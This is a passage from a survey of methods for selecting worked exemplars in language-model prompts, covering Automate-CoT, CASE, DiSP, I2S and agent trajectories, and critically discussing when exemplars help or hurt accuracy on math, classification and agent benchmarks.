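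To see what each step contributes, Liu and colleagues started with the buckets alone, then added the uncertainty filter and then the length rule, using Llama-2-13B on four datasets. Overall accuracy rose each time, most with the uncertainty filter. But the version without that filter writes only one chain per question, so it can't use voting, and they credit the larger gain to the voting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the filter itself helps.

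Their test of different limits is better evidence, because every version in it uses voting. Average accuracy on the same four datasets was 73.5% with a multiplier of 1.2, 72.5% with 1.4 and 71.9% with 1.6, so allowing more uncertain questions lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Using one fixed limit for all buckets did worse, with the best of the three they tried reaching 71.1%. The strictest gave only 68.5%, perhaps because a weak model answers few questions consistently enough to meet it.

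### Learning which exemplars work

With 100 candidates for each of eight slots, there are 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, possible prompts, which is too many to test. Automate-CoT, the method from Shum and colleagues that filters chains by their answers, therefore starts from a pool of 100 chains that passed the filter and learns a separate set of 100 probabilities for each slot, one per chain.

1. Draw several prompts, picking a chain for each slot according to that slot's probabilities.
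2. Run each prompt on a batch of ten training questions and record its loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
3. Raise the probabilities of chains from prompts that did better than average, and lower those from prompts that did worse.
4. Go through the 100 training questions several times. Then take the most probable chain for each slot, using the version that scores best on 100 separate validation questions.

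The update in step 3 is called a variance-reduced policy gradient. For slot *i* it is

gᵢ = 1/(I − 1) × Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄) × ∇ log P(tᵢₖ)

pᵢ ← proj(pᵢ − η gᵢ),

where *I* is the number of prompts drawn, Lₖ is the loss of the *k*-th prompt, L̄ is their average loss, and P(tᵢₖ) is the probability of the chain that slot *i* drew for that prompt. The step size is η, and "proj" adjusts the result so that the probabilities are never negative and add up to 1.

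Suppose two prompts have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, which differ from their average of 0.6 by −0.2 and +0.2. Slot 1 held chain 17 in the first prompt and chain 52 in the second, and each of the 100 chains had a probability of 0.01. In Shum and colleagues' derivation, ∇ log P is 1/0.01 = 100 for the chain drawn and −100 for all the others. Chain 17 gets a gradient of (−0.2 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = −40, chain 52 gets +40, and the other 98 get 0. The update subtracts the gradient, so chain 17 becomes more likely and chain 52 less likely.

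The method is called "variance-reduced" because it subtracts the average loss. Without this step, both chains, even the one from the better prompt, would become less likely to be selected relative to the 98 untried chains. The method still can't identify which of the eight chains made a prompt good, so it needs many draws before the differences average out. It also needs the probability the model assigned to the answer, which is not available for every commercial model.

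### How much learning gained

With code-davinci-002 and greedy decoding, Automate-CoT raised GSM8K accuracy from 63.1% with the hand-written exemplars to 67.6%. Average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 74.2% to 76.9% with code-davinci-002 and from 68.0% to 70.6% with text-davinci-002. With self-consistency, the gains were 2.2 and 3.7 points on the two models. Automate-CoT answered 84 more GSM8K questions correctly than the hand-written exemplars did, and 78 of those needed four or more steps.

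Random draws from the same filtered pool are a fairer baseline, since their chains are of the same kind and from the same source. The learned choice beat them on all six datasets where Shum and colleagues compared the two. With a pool of only 10 chains, Automate-CoT did no better than the hand-written exemplars, but it did better with 20 or more.

Some of the gain comes from order, because the method learns separate selection probabilities for each slot. The chosen GSM8K prompt scored 68.4%, and five random reorderings of the same exemplars averaged 67.1%. The method also responds to writing style. Shum and colleagues rewrote all eight chosen chains in a worse style, keeping the problems and steps the same, and had the method choose between the two versions of each. It chose the original all eight times, which would happen by chance once in 256 tries. The originals were also about 2% more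 accurate.

They compared Automate-CoT with other selection methods on gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Method | GSM8K | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written exemplars | 63.1 | 73.6 |
| Word-overlap search for similar questions | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Clustering with k-means | 66.4 | 73.8 |
| PromptPG, which learns to pick exemplars for each test question | 66.6 | 74.0 |
| Automate-CoT | 68.0 | 76.4 |

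Automate-CoT's lead over clustering is 2.6 points on average and 1.6 points on GSM8K, where it amounts to 21 questions. Shum and colleagues attribute the lead to difficulty. Most of the GSM8K exemplars that clustering picked had three or four steps, while one set that Automate-CoT picked ranged from three to eight and averaged 5.4. The explanation is plausible and fits the evidence for mixing difficulty levels, but they did not test it by running clustering on longer problems.

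The gain looks smaller against other methods than against the hand-written exemplars. The learned choice scored 67.6% on GSM8K, within a point of what Fu and colleagues got from code-davinci-002 with the longest chains and what Diao and colleagues got with uncertain questions. But when Shum and colleagues tested nine-step exemplars themselves, they got only 59.4%, so long chains seem less dependable. Learning the choice at least involves testing the exemplars on real questions before anyone uses them.

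### Searching with fewer model calls

*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit et al., 2025) introduces CASE, a method that aims to reduce the number of model calls the search needs. CASE treats choosing a set of five exemplars as a bandit problem, in which each trial runs one set on 20 validation questions. It predicts a set's accuracy from how similar its exemplars are to the validation questions, with a learned weight for each exemplar, and tests only the sets that look best or are hard to tell apart. On GSM8K, CASE needed 480 model calls (24 trials), while EXPLORA, an earlier method from the same line of work, needed 3,619. On a set of algebra problems, CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA, which always stops after ten rounds.

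With gpt-3.5-turbo and five exemplars, the GSM8K scores were 79.9% for CASE, 77.9% for EXPLORA, 73.5% for hand-written exemplars, 71.2% for Active-Prompt and 67.8% for random ones. CASE's 12-point lead over random exemplars is far bigger than any lead Shum and colleagues found, and the set-up may explain part of it. Purohit and colleagues set the model to avoid repeating words it had already used, but a solution to a word problem has to repeat numbers. Zhou and colleagues got 79.6%, about the same as CASE, with ordinary hand-written exemplars and a version of the same model.

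Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, chose the exemplars that produced the 79.9% score, and Llama-2-7B, another small model, chose a set that scored 77.8%. So a model that is cheap to run can choose exemplars for an expensive one, which is useful whatever the baseline.

### Predicting whether a prompt will work

Automate-CoT uses the same prompt for every question. DiSP, from *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), chooses a set of exemplars for each question without searching for the best one. It draws random sets and uses a small trained network to predict whether each set will lead to a correct answer.

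To get training data, they run the language model on each training question with 20 random sets. The share of sets that lead to the right answer gives the question's difficulty level:

| Level | Random sets that work | Most sets judged per question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% or more | 10 |
| Medium | 30% to 75% | 20 |
| Brittle | 10% to 30% | 30 |
| Hardest | Under 10% | None |

At test time, one network predicts the question's difficulty level from the question alone. A second network, trained for that level, checks random sets of examples one at a time and stops at the first one it accepts. The language model runs only after that. The networks for harder levels are larger. For the hardest level, DiSP skips the check, uses a random set and flags the question as risky.

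The limits in the last column come from 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ, the chance that at least one of *K* random sets works if a share ρ of such sets work. For a question at the bottom of the brittle level, with ρ = 0.1 and K = 30, that chance is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, but the judge still has to recognize a working set among the 30.

The difficulty levels also limit how much any selection method can help. With Llama-3-8B, the medium and brittle levels together held 28% of the questions in TREC (classifying questions by type), but only 11% in MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and under 1% in SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). The model answers nearly all the other questions correctly with almost any exemplars or incorrectly with almost any.

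DiSP had the best average accuracy over five classification datasets, with 77.6% on Llama-3-8B and 82.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. Wang, Yang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.4 points over strong learned baselines, which matches DiSP's lead over the next-best method on TREC. On average, the next-best method was a word-overlap search that learns nothing, and DiSP led it by 2.8 points with one model and 2.4 with the other. Two of the three learned methods they tested did worse with Llama-3-8B than a random set (72.1% and 71.5%, against 73.3%). The percentages in their tables fit test sets of about 150 questions, in which case the 3.4-point lead on TREC is five questions.

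All five datasets ask the model to pick one of a few labels without multi-step reasoning, so a trial takes little compute and has a clear result. On GSM8K, each trial would require generating a whole reasoning chain, and 20 trials for each of 1,000 training questions would take 20,000 chains. The judge's task might also be harder, since a reasoning chain can fail at any step for reasons that the question and exemplars don't show. Wang, Yang and colleagues leave tasks beyond classification to future work.

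### What each method costs

The table compares what each method requires on a dataset like GSM8K, with eight exemplars (five for CASE). The call counts cover choosing the exemplars but not answering the test questions.

| Method | What people must supply | Model calls to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chains | Solutions for the whole pool | None |
| Auto-CoT | Nothing | Eight or a few more |
| Synthetic Prompting | 2 to 8 solved problems | Up to about 4,000 |
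| RoSE | Nothing | None beyond the 20 votes per test question |
| Active-Prompt | Solutions to eight chosen questions | 10,000 |
| Automate-CoT | About 370 questions with answers | About 3,500 to 5,700 |
| CASE | A pool with solutions, and 20 questions with answers | 480 |
| DiSP | Training questions with answers | 20 per training question |

Automate-CoT's figure is a range because the paper's cost estimate assumes three passes over the training questions, while its description of the experiments says five. Both ends of the range include the roughly 170 calls estimated earlier for building the pool. RoSE appears to need no extra calls only because it always votes. Voting on GSM8K's test set takes 26,380 calls, against 1,319 for greedy decoding.

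DiSP's running time is better documented than the number of model calls it needs. Collecting the trials and training the networks took 6.7 minutes of GPU time per dataset, compared with 13 to 157 minutes for the three other learned methods. The networks are specific to one model, example pool and prompt format, so changing any of these usually means collecting the trials again.

For ordinary models, the calls cost very little. Shum and colleagues estimate that the learning stage of Automate-CoT costs $4.70 with gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming 750 input tokens and 150 output tokens per call. At the same rate, Active-Prompt's 10,000 calls would cost about $14. Labels cost more if the dataset doesn't include them, because someone has to write or check several hundred answers. With reasoning models, each call produces about 40 times as much text if traces average 6,100 tokens, like the AIME exemplars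 described earlier. A search that runs thousands of trials then becomes expensive.

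## Whether recent models gain from exemplars at all

Searching for good exemplars is worthwhile only if the model does better with exemplars than without them. Most of the gains described so far were in models from 2022 and 2023. On math problems, many newer models do just as well with a plain instruction to reason step by step as with exemplars, and reasoning models often do worse when the prompt contains exemplars.

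### GSM8K and MATH without exemplars

Cheng and colleagues ran the comparison on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MATH (5,000). They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) and Ministral 8B. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included instructions to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box, markup that makes the answer easy to find. They used greedy decoding throughout.

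The few-shot prompts used eight problems from the dataset's training set, chosen in seven ways. Four were random selection, similarity search, long chains and EXPLORA, the search method that CASE is meant to make more efficient. The other three favor varied sets.

In most combinations of model and dataset, eight exemplars did no better than none, however they were chosen, and often did worse. Cheng and colleagues then varied the number of exemplars with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts scored below the zero-shot prompt. On GSM8K, prompts with four or six long-chain exemplars came out ahead, but only by about 0.2 points, or two or three questions.

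### The answer-extraction fault

Exemplars had looked useful under the usual grading script. Popular evaluation toolkits such as OpenCompass and Open-Instruct take the last number in a GSM8K output as the model's answer. That works if the output ends with "So the answer is 6", the pattern used in the hand-written exemplars. Without exemplars, a model often puts its answer in a box and then keeps writing. In one problem about walking speed, the model correctly put 6 in the box, but the script extracted 12 and marked the output wrong.

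Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box. The eight hand-written exemplars had consistently beaten the zero-shot prompt on GSM8K, but after the change the zero-shot prompt beat everything else. However, they corrected only the zero-shot score and kept the few-shot scores from the old script. Correcting those scores could only narrow the gap, probably only slightly, because the exemplars end with a boxed answer. The comparison of selection methods doesn't have this problem because the researchers graded every output with the corrected script.

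They also used the old script to find out which part of an exemplar was helping. They first replaced each question with "xxx", then the reasoning too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage but reached the zero-shot level only at the last one, so an exemplar with no question or reasoning still helped if it showed the model how to end its answer. The earlier drops are harder to interpret, because an output could fail under that script for bad reasoning or bad layout.

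Grading by the last number in the output therefore favors few-shot prompts, and the size of the advantage depends on how much each model tends to write after its answer.

### Models that still gain

With the corrected script, Cheng and colleagues found clear gains from exemplars in the very small Llama 3.2-1B and in two older models, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no exemplars. Size alone doesn't separate the two groups, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has less than a quarter of Qwen-7B's parameters.

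Cheng and colleagues think training explains the difference. Developers now train models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, so eight more solutions add little, much as an expert doesn't need the worked examples that a beginner does. They didn't test this by varying the training, but it fits the earlier result for Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on reasoning chains and which did equally well with sound and nonsensical exemplars.

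Diffusion language models may still depend on exemplars. *LogicDiff* (2026) tests one called LLaDA, which starts from an output made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps. LLaDA scored 22.0% on GSM8K with no exemplars and 70.0% with eight. However, the run with exemplars allowed 512 tokens of output and the other only 256, so part of the gain may come from having more room to finish. The extra room probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a different procedure for filling in the blanks raised the zero-shot score to 60.7% within the same 256 tokens. That procedure added nothing when the prompt had exemplars.

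### Models that lose

Exemplars make some models less accurate. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) tested models specialized for reasoning on GSM8K, using exemplars written by people. Mathstral, a math model from Mistral, scored at most 74.1% with exemplars and 83.8% without. A Qwen model scored at most 83.4% with them and 88.6% without. The losses appeared with every answer-extraction method tested, so the last-number fault doesn't explain them.

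A likely cause is that human solutions in GSM8K are short, so a model that imitates them writes less reasoning than it would on its own. Cheng and colleagues suspected a similar effect in Ministral 8B, where the exemplars seemed to lead the model to oversimplify its reasoning.

Many developers reportedly still include dataset exemplars in the prompt when measuring official scores for new models. If so, some published GSM8K scores are too low, and a comparison between two models may partly measure which one the exemplars hurt less.

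### Better exemplars and damaged ones

Ordinary exemplars might be too easy for a strong model. To check, Cheng and colleagues had two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, write the solutions, then tested these exemplars on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. R1's solutions are long even for easy problems, so the researchers limited its exemplars to four per prompt. One problem asks how long Kalinda and her mother will take to finish a 360-piece puzzle if Kalinda places four pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. R1 writes several paragraphs, including a check that it has read the question correctly, before it reaches the answer of one hour.

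The stronger exemplars generally beat eight ordinary ones. In a few settings they also beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5-72B answered MATH questions with six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max, but in general the zero-shot prompt did about as well with far less text. So solution quality matters a little, mostly because better solutions avoid the harm that ordinary exemplars cause.

Next they damaged the solutions in the exemplars by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy barely changed in most settings. With Qwen2.5-72B, exemplars with half of their solution tokens replaced sometimes gave slightly higher accuracy than intact ones.

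### Do models ignore exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the exemplars and rely on the instruction. The experiment with damaged exemplars fits this, but it also fits a model that processes the exemplars and gains no new information from them, because either model would score the same with good and bad exemplars.

They also looked at attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model produces the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weights on the exemplars were low. The main figure shows one attention head (one of many parallel units) in the last layer, for one test question, and maps in the appendix that average the heads in each layer look similar. However, the maps show the weight on each token, and eight exemplars contain many hundreds of tokens. Small weights can add up to a large share of the total, so low weights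 per token are weak evidence that the model ignored the exemplars.

The paper's own error counts are the best evidence against the claim. With Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, the zero-shot and eight-exemplar prompts both failed on 91 questions. Only the zero-shot prompt failed on another 92, and only the eight-exemplar prompt failed on another 91. Both prompts were about 86% accurate, with 183 and 182 errors, but the choice of prompt changed the outcome on 183 questions, nearly 14% of the test.

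Greedy decoding has no randomness, so if the exemplars had no influence, the two sets of errors would match. But a mismatch doesn't show that the content of the exemplars mattered. A model can be close to switching between a right and a wrong answer on many questions, and any change to the prompt, even a reworded instruction, might change as many answers as the exemplars did. Comparing two zero-shot prompts with different wording would settle this, but Cheng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

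Choosing the right one of the two prompts for every question would give 1,228 correct answers out of 1,319, or 93.1%, but that requires knowing in advance which prompt will work. Any two attempts that fail on different questions offer the same sort of potential gain, and nobody seems to have found a reliable way to achieve it on math.

The claim also fails outside math. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues described earlier, exemplars raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on hard logic problems by almost 16 points, though its series gained nothing from them on GSM8K. A better summary is that exemplars add little on the kinds of problem a model already solves reliably.

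### Exemplars for reasoning models

Reasoning models are a harder test because they write thousands of tokens before answering and may lose track of their reasoning. *From Harm to Help* tested five such models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond questions, with the most similar problems retrieved from a collection of 114,000 that had solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Three of the models were from the Qwen3 series, and two were distilled from R1, meaning they were trained on its reasoning traces.

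All five models scored lower with exemplars on both benchmarks, and adding more exemplars lowered scores further. On AIME, scores fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one exemplar and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one and by 4 to 8 with three. The distilled models had trained on text in exactly the style of these exemplars, but this apparently did not prevent the drop.

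AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. A loss of 6 to 16 points is about two to five problems, and a loss of 35 is ten or eleven. The researchers report running every experiment five times and averaging the results, and their AIME scores are consistent with 150 graded answers per model (42.0%, for example, is 63 of 150). Averaging reduces the random variation from the model's sampling but not from the choice of problems, so another set of 30 might give gaps of a different size. The direction is more certain, since it is the same for five models and on GPQA's 198 questions.

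### Copying and failed transfer

The researchers split what the model does into two stages. It writes a trace *z* for the question *x*, then an answer *y*. With a set of exemplars *D* in the prompt, both stages depend on *D*:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D).

They give two causes for the losses. One is copying from a problem that only looks similar, as in the earlier case of the digits 1 to 8. In a clearer case, from chemistry, the exemplar follows a chain of reactions from an alkene through three other compounds to a carboxylic acid. The test question also involves compounds A to E, but the model has to identify them from measurements. It identified A as an alkyl halide because that would suit a familiar reaction, and ignored a signal in the data that pointed to a carbonyl group.

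The other cause is that the model fails to transfer the exemplar's strategy. In a seating problem, the exemplar turns a rule into a list of forbidden pairs of neighbors. The test question forbids anyone from having an occupied chair on both sides, which rules out three people in a row. The model should have listed the forbidden triples in the same way, but it kept the exemplar's constraint, that no two people may be adjacent, and solved the wrong problem.

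In a physics case, the exemplar finds how far a particle travels before it decays, in three steps:

1. τ_rest = ħ / Γ, the lifetime of the particle at rest.
2. τ_lab = γ τ_rest, the longer lifetime seen in the laboratory.
3. d = β c τ_lab, the distance.

The test question needed the same steps, but the model skipped the second one and used τ_rest in the third, so its distance was too short by a factor of γ. In another question it had to compare how likely two planets are to pass in front of their stars. It used only part of the exemplar's method and answered 3 instead of (9/2)^(1/3), or about 1.65.

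These cases show that both failures happen, but not that they account for the losses. The paper presents selected cases without reporting how often the failures occur, and models also skip steps without exemplars.

### Length as a third cause

The prompts were also very long, which might explain much of the loss. An AIME exemplar averages about 7,000 tokens, and the researchers capped the context at 32,000. If the cap covers both prompt and output, as it usually does, three exemplars leave about 11,000 tokens for the model's own work on a competition problem, so some traces may have hit the limit. GPQA exemplars average about 3,200 tokens, and the losses there were much smaller.

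*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) separates the effect of prompt length from that of exemplar content. Replacing random exemplars with ones retrieved from problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed lowered accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. The retrieved problems were hard, so their solutions were much longer. Cutting the number of retrieved exemplars until the prompt was as long as the random one brought accuracy back to about 68.10%.

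The loss came mainly from length. The 41.6-point drop isn't typical, because the researchers looked at settings where exemplars had already done worse than a step-by-step prompt. The result is still discouraging for Active-Prompt, which selects problems that a model solves only some of the time. Here, such problems did no better than random ones at equal length.

### Extracting the lesson before solving

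If the exemplar does harm by staying in the prompt, one remedy is to remove it before the model answers. *From Harm to Help* first tested a simple version, in which the model writes its trace with the exemplar present and then answers from the question and the trace alone. This replaces p(y | x, z, D) with p(y | x, z). It beat ordinary prompting with one exemplar but still did worse than no exemplar, which suggests that a good part of the harm occurs while the model writes the trace.

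Their full method, Insight-to-Solve or I2S, keeps the exemplar's solution away from that stage too:

1. Give the model the exemplar's question and the new question. Have it list how they are alike and how they differ, without solving anything.
2. Give it the exemplar's solution and this comparison. Have it write down only the techniques that are likely to carry over.
3. Give it the new question and those techniques, without the exemplar's solution, and have it solve the question.

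The published prompt for step 3 still includes the exemplar's question and the comparison. A longer version, I2S+, has up to three extra rounds in which the model looks for one problem in its own solution, works out a check for it and revises.

In one quantum mechanics question, the model had mistaken a squared inner product for a probability. It extracted four techniques from the exemplar: normalize the state, find the right eigenvector, project onto it and square. Using them, it reached the correct answer, 1/3.

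The table compares I2S and I2S+ with the same models given no exemplars, and with a majority vote over several answers written without exemplars. The researchers chose the vote over three answers to match I2S, because both process the question three times, and the vote over 32 as a rough match for I2S+.

| Model and benchmark | No exemplar | I2S | Vote over 3 | I2S+ | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
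| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

I2S and I2S+ both beat the question alone in every comparison, so the method does turn the loss from exemplars into a gain. But majority voting without exemplars gains nearly as much. I2S beats a three-sample vote by only two to four correct answers out of 150 on AIME and by about 0.2 points or less on GPQA. A 32-sample vote beats I2S+ in all three AIME rows and one GPQA row.

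The I2S+ scores are also slightly inflated, because the score for each model and benchmark is the best of three test scores, taken after one, two and three rounds of revision. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, scored 42.7% on AIME after one round and 40.7% after two.

The paper doesn't test I2S with an irrelevant exemplar, which would show whether the lesson or the extra rounds of thinking help. The nearest comparison is a method in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer without an exemplar. That method scored 45.3%, 56.7% and 34.7% on AIME with the three models, and I2S scored higher on two of them and lower on the third.

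The largest reported gain is GPT-4.1's rise on AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four more problems per run. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning best practices*, classes GPT-4.1 as a non-reasoning model. A model that doesn't write a long reasoning trace unprompted could gain a lot from any procedure that makes it work in stages. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points on AIME (four answers out of 150) and 1.7 on GPQA.

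Results on open-ended questions are mixed. I2S+ raised the 14B model from 57.7% to 68.4% on general questions, while the 7B model fell from 51.3% to 49.3%. GPT-4.1 generated the reference answers for these questions and judged the models' answers against them, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1.

### Shorter reasoning

Exemplars can shorten a model's answers by removing padding, but they can also remove steps the model needs. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared exemplars with instructions as ways to get shorter solutions from five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

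Instructions were an unreliable way to shorten answers. Adding "be concise" cut the average length on GSM8K by 11.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it had almost no effect on the two models specialized for math. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, went from 306 tokens to 304. Limiting answers to 100 words cut length by about a third and accuracy by about a tenth.

Eight exemplars shortened the reasoning of every model tested. The very terse hand-written exemplars from 2022 shortened it more than sampling 256 solutions and keeping the shortest correct one. Putting exemplars directly in the prompt slightly reduced accuracy, and it also makes every prompt longer, which offsets part of the saving from shorter reasoning.

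Munkhbat and colleagues therefore used exemplars only to produce training data. Each model solved training questions with and without exemplars in the prompt, then trained on its own shortest correct solution to each. With exemplars written by GPT-4o, the average GSM8K solution shrank from 242 tokens to 176, and accuracy stayed at 78.1%. The trained models need no exemplars at test time. Before this training, when asked how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it uses two blue and half as many white, Llama-3.1-8B restated the question and set out three labeled steps. A trained version answered in four short sentences.

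### Agents

The strongest recent evidence that exemplars help comes from agents, which carry out a task in steps and see the result of each action. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping. Each exemplar is a trajectory, the full record of one solved task, including the agent's thoughts, its actions and the results of those actions.

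The study started with no solved tasks, so GPT-4o attempted the 147 training tasks, and the attempts that passed the benchmark's automatic checks could then serve as exemplars for the tasks still unsolved. After several rounds, 141 tasks had solutions. This is the correct-answer filter with repeated attempts. It works better here than on word problems because the checks test whether the agent changed the right things in the apps and nothing else.

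The table gives GPT-4o's results on 168 test tasks. "Every variant" is the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three versions of the task.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Tasks solved | Every variant | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed trajectory, written by hand | 50.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random trajectory | 58.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One from the most similar task | 64.0 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
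| Two random trajectories | 58.9 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two chosen together for coverage | 65.8 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

Coverage here is the set method that Gupta, Gardner and Singh proposed in 2023. The best prompt solved almost twice as many tasks as the zero-shot prompt and took 47% fewer steps. Most of the gain came from showing any real trajectory, since a random one added 23.8 of the 30.7 points. This suggests that the agent mainly lacked knowledge of how the apps behave, which it could not have learned in training the way it learned arithmetic. A random trajectory by GPT-4o also beat the hand-written one, much as models in the many-exemplar experiments by Chung and colleagues did better with their own reasoning chains.

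Selection mattered more for consistency than for the share of tasks solved. Going from one random trajectory to two well-chosen ones raised the share of tasks solved by 6.9 points and the share of scenarios solved in every variant by 16.1 points.

Each extra trajectory is expensive because the agent rereads the whole prompt at every step. It adds around 100,000 tokens per task, and going from one trajectory to two raises the cost by 40%. Gupta and colleagues also tried snippets. At each step, they searched the stored trajectories for a thought similar to the agent's latest one, then added the matching step and the one after it to the end of the prompt for that turn only. Snippets cost very little and generally helped, but the agent solved 65.8% of tasks with two well-chosen trajectories whether or not snippets were added.

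Exemplars helped less on a harder test set with apps that appear in none of the trajectories. The agent solved 38.7% of those tasks with two chosen trajectories, against 33.6% with the fixed one. GPT-4o's trajectories also helped the smaller GPT-4o mini. Both models are from 2024, and the experiment gives little evidence about agents that already work for hours without help.

Exemplars can also help with predictions that depend on local habits. In *TransMode-LLM* (2026), language models predicted which means of transport a traveler would choose, and few-shot prompts beat zero-shot ones in most cases. The researchers tried between one and ten examples in each setting and compared the best result with a single zero-shot score, a method that favors few-shot prompts. Even so, some models did better without examples. The researchers suggest that the strongest reasoning models have already learned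 enough about travel to not need them.

### Current models and their developers' advice

Nobody seems to have published this kind of comparison for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The 2026 papers above mostly use older or smaller models. GSM8K would be a poor test for the newer ones, since GPT-4o mini already scored about 94% on it in 2024. The results on reasoning models are probably the closest guide. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, always has its thinking mode on, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, so findings on models that answer without a long trace may not apply to it.

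Developers' guidance has moved away from exemplars for reasoning. In its guide for reasoning models, written for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI advises trying a prompt without examples first. It recommends adding a few only when the output has complex requirements, and making sure they match the instructions closely. It also advises against telling these models to think step by step. According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek evaluated R1 without exemplars because of concern that the standard ones would lower its scores.

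OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* consists almost entirely of written instructions to adapt and doesn't suggest adding worked examples. It recommends showing the model a reference only for visual design, where an image can convey details that are hard to put into words.

Model developers still recommend examples for other uses. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, written when GPT-5.5 was current, illustrates few-shot prompting with a prompt that labels product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. The prompt has one review for each label and no reasoning chains, and the guide advises covering a diverse range of inputs. For coding, it recommends concrete examples of how to call tools, which agrees with the results on agents. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* describes examples mainly as a way to control format, phrasing and scope, and recommends always adding clear instructions.

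Anthropic is the most positive of the three. Its current guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and says a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. It recommends examples that are close to the real use, varied enough that the model doesn't pick up an accidental pattern, and set apart from the instructions with tags. In 2024 Anthropic recommended three to five examples and stated "More examples = better performance", a claim that the current section on examples doesn't repeat.

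None of this advice comes with test results, and it covers examples of every kind, so it is weak evidence about exemplars for math or logic. There is also less reason now to use examples to set the output format. Anthropic suggests trying a direct request for the structure first, because newer Claude models can reliably follow complex formats when told to. Anthropic and OpenAI also both offer a setting that forces the output to fit a given structure.

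Some selection methods can't run as published on the newest models. OpenAI lists setting the sampling temperature and returning word probabilities as unsupported on GPT-6.2. Automate-CoT needs those probabilities to score its trial prompts, so anyone using it with GPT-6.2 would have to score each trial as right or wrong, or let another model choose the exemplars.

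## Testing a chosen set of exemplars

Published results can't tell anyone whether a particular set of exemplars will help their model on their questions, because the gains vary too much between models and datasets. Testing the set directly takes a few thousand model calls:

1. Split the questions into a pool that supplies the exemplars, a validation set for comparing candidate sets, and a test set to use once at the end.
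2. Fix the wording of the prompt and the rule that extracts the answer from the output.
3. If there are several candidate sets, pick one by its validation score.
4. Score the zero-shot prompt on the test set.
5. Score at least five random sets from the same pool, each with as many exemplars as the chosen set.
6. Score the chosen set.
7. Compare the prompts question by question, then by difficulty.

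### Keeping the test questions apart

Zhang and colleagues drew Auto-CoT's exemplars from the test questions, without using the known answers. A few test questions therefore appear in the prompt with a model-written answer, which the model presumably copies, right or wrong. On AQuA this affects four of the 254 questions, or 1.6%, and Auto-CoT beat the hand-written exemplars by only 0.7 points.

A random split isn't always enough, because datasets such as MathQA contain near-copies of the same question with different numbers. All versions of a question should go into the same group.

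### Baselines

The zero-shot prompt is the first one to test because it is the cheapest to run, and with recent models it is often the best. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording in questions affects models, also compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on twelve open models. On GSM8K, accuracy averaged 80.9% with no exemplars and 74.9% with eight, probably because the simple exemplars constrained how the models reasoned.

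Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, are a partial exception. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, the quality and length of the exemplars can substantially change a base model's score, and longer reasoning chains generally helped on 500 MATH problems. But on harder problems, the evaluators switched to zero-shot prompts because exemplars can limit how long a model reasons.

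Random sets show how much of a gain comes from having any exemplars. The same person or model should write the solutions for both the random sets and the chosen one, as in Diao and colleagues' Random-CoT baseline.

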